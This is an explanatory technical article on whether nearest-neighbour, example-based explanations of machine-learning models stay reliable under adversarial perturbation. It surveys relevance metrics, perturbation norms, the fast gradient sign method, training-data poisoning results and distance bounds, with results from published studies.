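# Reliability of nearest-neighbour example explanations under adversarial perturbation

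## What is a nearest-neighbour explanation, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

A nearest-neighbour explanation justifies a machine-learning model's output by showing the training records most similar to the input. For example, a radiologist might see an image classifier's diagnosis alongside the five most similar training scans, each with its label. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter the model's output or a tool's explanation of that output.

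The best-known example of an adversarial perturbation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers changed its pixels by an amount too small for a person to see, the same classifier labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

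If a user doubts the label "gibbon" and asks to see similar training images, the tool might return pandas, gibbons, or some other animal against a similar background. The result depends on how the tool measures similarity and on what the person who altered the photograph was trying to achieve.

### Ranking the training records

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys the several kinds of explanation that consist of training records. It describes the retrieval of similar examples as most often a k-nearest-neighbour search, which fetches the k training records closest to the input. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general description. A relevance metric R(test, train) gives each training record a score, which is higher when the record counts as more relevant to the test input. The tool then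 shows the k records with the highest scores.

The calculation uses the test input together with the model's predicted label, because the true label is unknown when the model is in use. Some relevance metrics ignore the predicted label, but the rankings from those that use it can change merely because the prediction has changed.

Before comparing two records, a tool usually has to turn each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The function that does this is called the feature map, written φ.

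The simplest feature map is φ(x) = x, which leaves the input as recorded, such as the pixel values of an image or the values in a table row. The training records closest to the input in this raw feature space are its raw neighbours. Text has no such obvious vector, but searching for documents that share words with the input serves a similar purpose.

The main alternative is φ(x) = h(x), where h(x) holds the activations of a hidden layer. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before, until the last layer produces a score for every possible label. The vector of activations that a layer computes for an input is the input's representation at that layer, and the training records with the closest representations are its representation neighbours. Each layer therefore has its own neighbours. The usual choice is the last hidden layer, one step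 before the output, which Caruana and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 1999. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, instead search at every layer and treat each layer's neighbours as an explanation of that layer's result. Poché and colleagues also describe tools that compromise by keeping the raw features but weighting each one by how much it matters to the trained network.

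Once φ is fixed, the tool still needs a way to compare vectors. Two are common:

- Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖. The relevance metric is minus its square, so that closer records score higher.
- Cosine similarity is the dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′) divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the directions of the two vectors and reaches its maximum, 1, when the directions coincide.

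Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can pick different nearest neighbours. Take an input with the vector (1, 1) and two training records, (1, 0) and (3, 3). By Euclidean distance, (1, 0) is nearer, at 1 against about 2.8. By cosine similarity, (3, 3) is nearer, with a score of 1 against about 0.71. On raw pixels, the two measures treat brightness differently. Doubling every pixel value leaves the cosine similarity to the original at 1 but moves the image a long way in Euclidean distance.

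Newer methods mostly vary these ingredients rather than replace them. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) take the representation from a network and use a k-nearest-neighbour classifier to predict from it, so a training record's weight in the explanation is its actual weight in the output. They found that a few records could account for a prediction, with no loss of accuracy compared with the original network. *NObSP* (2026) uses cosine similarity between vectors that describe how the model arrived at its score for the predicted class.

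A relevance metric can measure influence instead of distance. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) defines influence functions for machine learning. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test input (a measure of the model's error on that input) would change if training gave one record slightly more weight. Highly influential records may look nothing like the input.

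The choice of k also affects what a user learns. With k = 1, a single swap at the top of the ranking replaces the whole explanation. With a larger k, one swap changes only part of it, but a good selection is still not guaranteed. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) ranked about 86,600 training documents for each of 1,000 test inputs, using three language models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, and examined selections of 1, 5, 10 and 25 documents. They scored each selection by how well a combination of its loss gradients (the directions in which each document would push the model's parameters) could reproduce the gradient of the test input. Common ways of selecting documents often scored worse than a random draw. They argue that this is partly because the top-ranked documents tend to include outliers with high influence scores for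 almost any input, as well as documents that repeat one another. They did not test whether people find the better-scoring selections more useful.

### Perturbations and their budgets

The altered input is x + δ, where δ lists the change to every feature. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. Interpreting ε requires knowing the norm, which is the rule for turning δ into a single size. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single feature. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

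Consider a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness levels from 0 to 255. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 2 levels, the L∞ norm of the change is 2 and its L2 norm is 200. If the attacker instead shifts one pixel by 150 levels, both norms are 150. An L∞ budget of 8 allows the first change but forbids the second. An L2 budget of 160 does the reverse, even though a person would be more likely to notice the single-pixel change. Norms are therefore convenient but rough measures of how noticeable a change is.

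Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) chose L∞ in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* because it tightly controls how far each feature can move. Goodfellow and colleagues also used L∞ in the panda attack, when they attacked GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They moved each pixel by ε = 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale for pixel values is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

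What makes such a change adversarial is its direction. The method behind the altered panda, the fast gradient sign method, has three steps. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether raising its value would increase or reduce the model's error. It throws away the size of each entry and keeps the sign. Then it moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error:

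δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also describes an iterative version, which takes several smaller steps, clips the result to stay within ε, and produces better results than the single step. Papernot and McDaniel note that deep networks withstand random perturbations of their inputs but remain vulnerable to small deliberate ones. So showing that a tool can cope with noisy photographs doesn't show that it can cope with an attacker.

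### What the attacker wants

The panda attack targeted only the prediction, so whatever a nearest-neighbour tool would have displayed for the altered image was a side effect. Such an attacker may still have to consider the explanation, because a user who sees a panda labelled "gibbon" will suspect something is wrong. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, point out that the attack makes more sense where people are unsure, as in a difficult medical diagnosis. There an attacker could even steer the model towards a mistake the expert has already made, and so confirm it. A supporting explanation could make the wrong label more persuasive.

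Another kind of attack changes the explanation but not the predicted label. For a nearest-neighbour tool, this means changing which examples the user sees. Ghorbani and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding the perturbation δ that makes the explanation of x + δ differ as much as possible from the explanation of x, while keeping the L∞ norm of δ at or below ε and the predicted label unchanged. They argue that such attacks may be especially hard to detect because the label stays the same. Most later work on these attacks concerns heat maps, which mark the important pixels of an image, rather than training examples. In *eXIAA*, for instance, Pesce and Wei (2025) changed the heat maps of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, in a single step, without access to the models' weights and without changing the predicted class.

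An attacker can also alter the training data. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 images, keeping all but the top layer of an existing network fixed. For each of the 591 test images (out of 600) that it labelled correctly, they tried to make the retrained model get that image wrong by altering training images too slightly for anyone to see. Altering one training image was enough in 335 cases (57%), altering two in 77%, and altering ten in all but one. They expected the attack to become harder as the training set grows, and 1,800 images is a small set. The result still matters for example-based explanation because the tool draws its examples from the training set. A corrupted record can distort the model, and the tool can then show that record to the user as evidence for the distorted output.

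In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call attacks on predictions "evasion" and attacks on training data "poisoning". Their index of attacks has no entry for an attack that changes only the explanation. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) covers such attacks, and also attackers who can retrain the model so that its explanations mislead while it remains accurate.

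### Three meanings of "reliable"

A "reliable" explanation may mean one that is faithful, plausible or stable. Whether a nearest-neighbour explanation remains reliable under any of these attacks depends on which meaning is used.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two should be kept separate. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would not have needed the explanation. They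 prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and will misdescribe it for some inputs.

When an explanation is a training example, its plausibility often depends mainly on whether the example's label matches the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues observe that if a tool supports the prediction "cat" with a picture of a dog, users may conclude that the model is broken even when the prediction is right.

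Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it by searching the neighbourhood of an input x for the point x′ that maximises

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the explanation of x, written as a vector. A large value means that a small step in the input can produce a big jump in the explanation. In one of their tests, a classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff and a barely altered copy the same label, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet the two heat maps were remarkably different. There is no ideal value of the ratio, so they use it only to compare methods with one another.

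A list of training examples is not naturally a vector, and Ghorbani and colleagues use simpler measures for lists. One is top-k intersection, the number of items that appear in the top k both before and after the perturbation. If a tool shows five images and two of them remain after the perturbation, the overlap is two out of five. Another is the rank correlation between the two complete rankings. The overlap is more informative for someone reading the explanation, because rank correlation also counts changes far down the list that no user would see.

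*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) notes that the usual definition of stability assumes the model behaves the same way on x and x′. The bull mastiff example satisfies this assumption, at least in the model's output, but the panda example violates it because the label changed.

The three properties can conflict. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should stay stable when the model it explains is not, and they doubt that there is a single answer. Someone debugging the model probably wants to see everything that affected the output, including the unstable parts, while someone using the model to learn about the world needs an explanation at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more stable.

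## Do raw neighbours show what a model treats as similar?

Raw neighbours do not reliably show what a model treats as similar, even on unaltered inputs. A search for raw neighbours compares the input with the training records and does not use the model, so it returns the same records however good or bad the model is. The model may still treat those records as similar to the input, which is common on easy data, such as handwritten digits, and much less common on photographs.

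### Using the trained model to measure distance

In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed using the trained model to measure the distance between cases. Their network predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. For a new patient, the method retrieves the representation neighbours, which are the patients whose hidden-layer activations are closest to the new patient's by Euclidean distance, as Keane and Kenny explain in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (2019).

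Suppose the records include how far each patient lives from the hospital, and the network has learned to ignore it. Two patients with identical symptoms would be far apart in the raw data if one lived near the hospital and the other lived far away. Their hidden activations would be almost the same, so Caruana's method would pair them.

A decision tree has no hidden layers, but it also groups records, using a series of tests to send each one to a leaf, where the tree gives its prediction. Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues explain in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning* that Caruana's version for trees treats the cases in one leaf as similar. If a tree's only test of age is whether the patient is over 65, patients aged 66 and 90 can share a leaf, but patients aged 64 and 66 cannot. Raw distance on age would pair 64 with 66. Chizzali's *LeafSim*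 (2022) extends the idea to models that combine many trees by counting the trees in which two records land in different leaves.

According to Poché and colleagues, Caruana avoided raw distance because a similarity measure must include the model to explain it. Distances between inputs mainly describe the data. However, the 1999 paper was only a proposal, and Keane and Kenny note that it gave no detailed results or user trials.

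Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, took 1,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At each layer of a network, they found the nearest training image to each test image by cosine similarity and checked whether its label matched the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10 the labels matched for 32.8% of images at the first layer, one step from the pixels, and for 88.1% at the last. On MNIST they matched for 96.2% at the first layer, and this rose to 99.8%. Digits with similar early features are usually the same digit, so the choice of layer matters little on MNIST.

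A neighbour can share the predicted label without having influenced the prediction. To test for influence, Yadav and Chaudhuri found each test image's nearest training images at the last layer, removed them from the training set, and retrained the network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the predicted label changed for 21.2% of test images after they removed one neighbour and for 19.5% after they removed twenty. On MNIST, it changed for 1% or fewer. If the neighbours were responsible for the predictions, removing more of them should have changed more labels. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining training images contained enough information to replace the missing ones. They report no comparison with retraining on the full data, so some of the changes may be due to the randomness of training.

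Representation neighbours therefore don't show which records caused the prediction, except in models that predict directly from their neighbours.

### Twin systems

Another approach keeps the raw features but weights them by their importance to the model. Suppose a network predicts house prices, and location affects its predictions much more than floor space does. House A differs from the house in question only by 3 units in floor space, and house B differs only by 2 units in location score. Without weights, B is nearer. If location counts four times as much as floor space, the distances become 3 for A and 8 for B, so A is nearer.

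The feature weights may have to change from one input to another. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, use a network that predicts blood alcohol from the time since a person stopped drinking, among other features. The level rises for a while and then falls, so the effect of time depends on whether the level is still rising. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to the closest copies. The size of each coefficient then becomes that feature's weight in the search for neighbours.

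Kenny and Keane (2019) developed this into a general design in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. A twin system pairs a neural network with a nearest-neighbour system that uses the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the nearest-neighbour system uses weights taken from the network to find training cases that explain them.

Their best method, COLE, compares the contributions of features instead of their values. In a linear model, the contribution of feature i is its value times its weight, cᵢ = xᵢwᵢ. A feature with zero weight contributes nothing, so differences in its value don't affect the comparison. A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so COLE estimates contributions by tracing an output score back to the features, using the same techniques that produce heat maps. It then runs an ordinary nearest-neighbour search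 on the contributions.

To compare methods, Kenny and Keane had the nearest-neighbour system make its own predictions and counted how often those predictions matched the network's. Across seven tabular datasets, unweighted raw distance agreed with the network on an average of 91.1% of test cases, while the best version of COLE reached 99.0%. The gap varied widely between datasets. Agreement rose from 79.0% to 100% on Nursery, but only from 98.7% to 99.1% on Adult Census.

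In the five image tests, the baseline already measured distance between activations in a layer inside the network. It averaged 84.9%, while COLE averaged 99.6% on the same layer. Distance between activations counts every unit equally, even though some units matter more to the prediction than others.

COLE's agreement scores are probably somewhat inflated. For networks with several classes, COLE calculates each record's contributions towards the class the network predicts for it, so the contributions already contain information about the prediction. This should make agreement easier. Kenny and Keane also removed the training cases the network misclassified. With those cases left in, agreement was lower, but the ranking of the methods didn't change appreciably.

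The study didn't measure whether the cases help users, but one example suggests how they might. The network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the three nearest training images were all zeros that looked like sixes, so a user could see why the network had made the mistake.

### Fourteen relevance metrics compared

Hanawa and colleagues tested fourteen relevance metrics on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, using logistic regression and deep neural networks. They repeated each test ten times. Each time, they trained a model on a subset of the training data, drew 500 test inputs and scored every record in the subset for relevance to each input.

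The model randomisation test checks whether a metric meets a minimum condition for faithfulness. The metric ranks the training records for the same input twice, once using the trained model and once using a model with random parameters. The two models work very differently, so a metric that reflects the model should produce very different rankings. The metric passes if the correlation between the two rankings is near zero.

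The other two tests concern plausibility. In the identical class test, the top-ranked training record must have the label the model predicted. The identical subclass test is stricter. The researchers randomly merged the original classes into two groups, A and B, and trained the model to tell only A from B. For each input the model classified correctly, the top-ranked record had to come from the same original class as the input. If cats and frogs were both in group A, for example, a frog would be a poor explanation for a cat.

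The table gives the average success rates and their spread.

| Metric | What it compares | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (L2) | Raw features | Failed | 0.615 ± 0.261 | 0.644 ± 0.264 |
| Euclidean (L2) | Last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 ± 0.106 | 0.631 ± 0.237 |
| Euclidean (L2) | All hidden layers | Failed | 0.848 ± 0.128 | 0.691 ± 0.211 |
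| Cosine | Raw features | Failed | 0.669 ± 0.248 | 0.621 ± 0.242 |
| Cosine | Last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 ± 0.098 | 0.636 ± 0.234 |
| Cosine | All hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 ± 0.110 | 0.738 ± 0.166 |
| Dot product | Raw features | Failed | 0.336 ± 0.187 | 0.346 ± 0.201 |
| Dot product | Last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 ± 0.344 | 0.284 ± 0.122 |
| Dot product | All hidden layers | Failed | 0.630 ± 0.353 | 0.488 ± 0.267 |
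| Influence function | Loss gradients | Passed | 0.372 ± 0.270 | 0.309 ± 0.174 |
| Relative influence function | Loss gradients | Passed | 0.779 ± 0.309 | 0.659 ± 0.266 |
| Fisher kernel | Loss gradients | Passed | 0.226 ± 0.103 | 0.180 ± 0.076 |
| Gradient dot product | Loss gradients | Passed | 0.701 ± 0.287 | 0.403 ± 0.131 |
| Gradient cosine | Loss gradients | Passed | 0.996 ± 0.009 | 0.753 ± 0.196 |

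Raw distance fails the randomisation test by construction. It doesn't use the model, so randomising the model leaves the ranking unchanged and the correlation is exactly 1. Metrics that use all hidden layers do depend on the model, but their correlations still exceeded 0.7 on some datasets. Perhaps the layers of a random network preserve much of the input's structure.

On the identical class test, last-layer distance scores 0.880 and raw distance scores 0.615. On the identical subclass test, they score about the same, at 0.631 and 0.644. A last layer that has learned to separate two broad groups may keep less information about the types within each group. A raw neighbour can therefore match the input's subclass as well as a last-layer neighbour does, even though the raw neighbour carries no information about the model.

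Gradient cosine did best on both plausibility tests. For each record, it takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, then computes the cosine similarity between the gradients of the test input and the training record. Hanawa and colleagues explain its success using logistic regression, where the metric splits into two factors:

R = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

The residual r is the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the record's label and 0 elsewhere. Suppose there are three classes and the model gives the test input probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so it predicts the first class. With that class as the label, the test residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training record from the first class might have the residual (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), whose dot product with the test residual is 0.09. A record from the second class might have (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), which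 gives −0.11. This dot product is the first factor, and it can never be negative for two records with the same label, but it can be for records with different labels.

The score of 0.996 is partly built in, because the metric uses the labels and the test checks whether the labels match. The subclass result is better evidence for the metric. The residuals alone did no better than chance on that test, so the rest of the gradient must have supplied the useful information.

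Influence functions also use the labels but scored only 0.372, because they work like a dot product, which grows with the length of the vectors. If the test vector has length 1, a training record with length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 has a dot product of 0.9, while a nearly unrelated record with length 50 and a cosine of 0.05 has a dot product of 2.5. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few records with extremely long vectors repeatedly ranked first, whatever their class. Relative influence functions cancel out the lengths, and this alone raised the score to 0.779.

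Influence functions may still be faithful despite the low score. They passed the randomisation test, and a record can be influential without looking convincing to a user.

The three tests use ordinary test data, not adversarial inputs, so a metric that passes all of them could still be easy to manipulate.

### Finding the text behind a language model's output

With language models, the search often starts from the text the model wrote instead of the text it was given. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that traces a model's output back to trillions of tokens of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the procedure:

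1. Split the output into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of tokens that appears verbatim in the training text, using an index called a suffix array.
3. Adjust the ends of each match so that it doesn't break up a word.
4. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one.

In an example about the singer Celine Dion, one match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". The tool found each fragment word for word in the training text, but not the whole sentence.

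Verbatim matching is a raw-space explanation because it compares words and uses none of the model's activations. Two different models that produced the same sentence would therefore get the same matches. Matching is still useful for confirming that the matched text is in the training data, but it doesn't establish that the model relied on that text.

OLMoTrace can also miss a source after superficial edits. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which variables and other items had been renamed. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each changed name breaks a match, and the short fragments that remain occur in many documents.

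*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B, a language model with openly available training data. Little of the output matched the training text verbatim. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference, but a user would still learn little from the matches about why the model made its decision.

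Other methods look for similar text instead of exact copies. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) includes three scores based on shared words and two based on embeddings, which are vectors a model computes to capture a text's meaning. The shared-word scores are clearly raw comparisons, but the embeddings are harder to classify because they come from separate models made by Nvidia and the team behind Qwen. They can match a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but they reflect what those other models treat as similar. Using the same embeddings to explain a different language model would give the same text the same neighbours, so this method would fail the randomisation test, as raw distance does.

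*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this with a true representation-neighbour search, which uses the encoder that feeds the model's own predictions. The paper claims only that the model represents the retrieved text and the output similarly, and it explicitly does not claim that the text influenced the output.

Methods meant to measure influence usually compare gradients. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes two of them. TracIn adds up the dot products of the training and test gradients at several points during training, weighted by the learning rate. LESS uses cosine similarity instead, so that long answers don't dominate because of their gradient size. Both depend on the model, although they compare directions of parameter change instead of activations.

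*Select or Project?* (2026) proposes a basic check for gradient methods that rank training examples by influence. It paraphrases each training example and uses the paraphrase as the query. The original should rank first, because the two versions should push the model's parameters in similar directions. A method that fails this check can't be trusted to rank influence, but passing alone doesn't show that a method is reliable.

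## Why can a small change move the model's neighbours but not the raw ones?

A small change to an input can alter its raw distances to training records only slightly, because raw distance measures the size of the change directly. A neural network can magnify the same change many times, so the input's representation may move close to those of training records that were far away. Even a tiny change can still reorder the raw neighbours when many training records are almost equally close to the input.

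### A limit on how far raw neighbours can move

The limit comes from the triangle inequality, which states that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Let x be the input, t any training record and δ the perturbation. The direct route from x + δ to t is no longer than the route that goes back to x first:

‖x + δ − t‖ ≤ ‖x − t‖ + ‖δ‖

Swapping x and x + δ gives the lower bound, ‖x + δ − t‖ ≥ ‖x − t‖ − ‖δ‖. The distance to each training record t therefore changes by at most ‖δ‖, whichever direction the attacker chooses for δ.

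Suppose a tool shows the k nearest records. Let dₖ be the distance from the original input to the last record shown, and dₖ₊₁ the distance to the first record left out. After the perturbation, the records shown are all within dₖ + ‖δ‖ of the input, and every other record is at least dₖ₊₁ − ‖δ‖ away. The same k records must stay on display if

dₖ₊₁ − dₖ > 2‖δ‖

For example, if the fifth neighbour is at distance 10 and the sixth at 13, a perturbation with a norm below 1.5 cannot change which five records the user sees, though it may change their order.

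If the gap is smaller than 2‖δ‖, a new record can enter the list, but only if it was already within dₖ + 2‖δ‖ of the original input. Its new distance must be at most dₖ + ‖δ‖, and the perturbation changes each distance by at most ‖δ‖. With dₖ = 10 and ‖δ‖ = 1, the limit is 12.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove a matching bound for classifiers that give an input the label of the closest stored example. The label can't change until the perturbation reaches half the difference between the input's distance to the nearest example with a wrong label and its distance to the nearest example with the right one. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so the bound also holds for distances other than the Euclidean one, as long as the perturbation is measured with the same distance.

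For Euclidean distance there is also an exact answer. The points equally far from records A and B form a flat plane halfway between them, and B overtakes A when the input crosses that plane. If the input is at distance d_A from A and d_B from B, its distance to the plane is

(d_B² − d_A²) / (2‖A − B‖)

Suppose A is at distance 10, B is at distance 11, and the two records are 5 apart. The triangle inequality requires a change of at least 0.5, half the gap between the two distances, but the plane is 2.1 away, so the attacker needs a change about four times as large. The difference is similar on real data. For a classifier with 4,000 stored examples of handwritten digits from MNIST, Voráček and Hein report an average half-gap bound of 0.39, while the smallest change that altered the label averaged 1.99.

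The attacker has more planes to choose from when the tool shows more than one record. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, describe the region of inputs that share the same k nearest records. Each face of this region lies on the plane between a record that is shown and one that is not, and crossing the face swaps the two. For n training records, the region has at most k(n − k) faces. A tool that shows 5 records out of 50,000 could therefore have up to 249,975 swaps, and the attacker only has to cross the closest face to change which records are shown.

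### Why near ties are common

In high dimensions, the gaps between successive neighbours tend to be small. If the records spread evenly in m dimensions, the number within distance r grows as r to the power m. Increasing the distance by 10% multiplies the number of records by 1.21 in two dimensions and by about 17 in 30 dimensions. So if one record lies within distance 10 in 30 dimensions, we would expect about 17 within distance 11.

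So a raw explanation can switch to entirely different records that are nearly as close to the input as the old ones. A user who sees five new photographs may still think the explanation has failed.

Adding training data makes the gaps smaller still. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) prove that, for a fixed k, the smallest change that alters the label predicted by the k nearest neighbours shrinks to zero as the training set grows, wherever inputs of the same kind can have either of two labels. With enough records, any such input will have a record with the other label very close to it.

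A small change to the input won't change the label of its single nearest neighbour if all the nearby records have the same label. Suppose every training record within 2r + Δ of the input has the same label, and at least one is within Δ. After a change of size r, that record is at most r + Δ from the altered input, so the nearest record is too. The nearest record is therefore within 2r + Δ of the original input and has the same label, even if the tool now shows a different record.

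### The same limit after a network has stretched the change

A function h has Lipschitz constant L if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L:

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The perturbation can therefore move the representation by up to L‖δ‖. By the earlier argument, the k nearest neighbours in representation space cannot change if the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th distances is greater than 2L‖δ‖. Any record that newly enters was at most 2L‖δ‖ farther away than the old k-th neighbour. Raw feature space is the case L = 1. If L is 50, a perturbation of norm 1 could in principle bring in a record that was 100 units farther away than the old k-th neighbour.

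How easily an attacker can move the neighbours depends on how much the network stretches the attacker's change relative to how far apart it places the training records. L alone doesn't determine this. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies L by 10, but it also multiplies every distance between representations by 10, so the neighbours are exactly as easy to move as before.

The same reasoning works for cosine similarity if the tool first rescales every representation to length 1, because ranking the rescaled vectors by Euclidean distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine similarity. L must then apply to the network and the rescaling together.

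Depth can make L large. If each of ten layers at most doubles distances, the whole network could multiply them by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The actual factor is usually lower, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most.

The number of features matters too, as an invented example with a very simple representation shows. An input has 100 features, each standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training data. The representation is a single number, the sum of the features:

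h(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀

Record A is at raw distance 4 from the input and has the same sum. Record B is at raw distance 12, and its sum is larger by 10. A is the nearest record by either measure. The attacker then adds 0.1 to every feature of the input. The norm of this change is √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, and the input's sum rises by 100 × 0.1 = 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance to A | 4 | √17 ≈ 4.12 |
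| Raw distance to B | 12 | √143 ≈ 11.96 |
| Difference in h from A | 0 | 10 |
| Difference in h from B | 10 | 0 |

A is still by far the closest record in raw feature space, but B is now the nearest in the representation. The raw gap was 8, well above the bound of 2‖δ‖ = 2, so the raw neighbour could not change. The sum has a Lipschitz constant of √100 = 10, so the bound for the representation is 2L‖δ‖ = 20. The gap there was only 10, too small to guarantee that the neighbour would stay the same.

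The attacker could have succeeded with just over half the change. Adding slightly more than 0.05 to every feature, a change with a norm of about 0.5, raises the input's sum by more than 5 and brings it closer to B's sum than to A's. The attacker would need a change with a norm of at least 4, in the best direction, to make B the nearest raw neighbour. Adding the same amount to every feature would work only if that amount exceeded 6.4 standard deviations.

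Random noise does much less damage because most of its changes cancel. If the sign of each 0.1 is random, the norm is still 1, but the sum typically moves by only about 1, so A remains the nearest record in the representation. The adversarial change shifts every feature in the same direction, so the changes add up. With 10,000 features instead of 100, adding 0.1 to each would give a norm of 10 and raise the sum by 1,000, so the stretching factor would be 100.

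The representation can also be more stable than the raw features. If someone adds 1 to half of the features and subtracts 1 from the other half, the change has norm 10 but leaves the sum, and therefore the representation, the same. The raw neighbours could be very different, while the representation neighbours would be identical. A Lipschitz constant describes only the direction that the network stretches most, and an attacker will look for that direction.

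### How large the effect is on real images

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a common L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing every value by this much moves the image an L2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, so its Euclidean distance to any training image changes by at most 1.74. A training image can therefore enter the k nearest neighbours only if it was at most 3.48 farther away than the original k-th neighbour. For comparison, two images whose values all differ by 0.2 are about 11 apart.

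In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes). For each test image, they found the L∞ distance to the closest training image with a different label. They then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

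| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance to another class | Mean distance to another class | Mean distance with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.990 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.274 | 0.271 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 | 0.492 | 0.483 |

The two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart. Yang and colleagues excluded a few training images from the SVHN and Restricted ImageNet measurements because the images were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels.

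On CIFAR-10, the smallest L∞ distance from a test image to a training image of another class is 0.220, about seven times the budget, so an attacker within the budget can't turn a test image into anything close to a training image from another class. This comparison is valid only because the budget is also an L∞ distance. The 0.220 shouldn't be compared with the L2 figure of 1.74, because two images 0.220 apart in L∞ could be anywhere from 0.220 to about 12.2 apart in L2.

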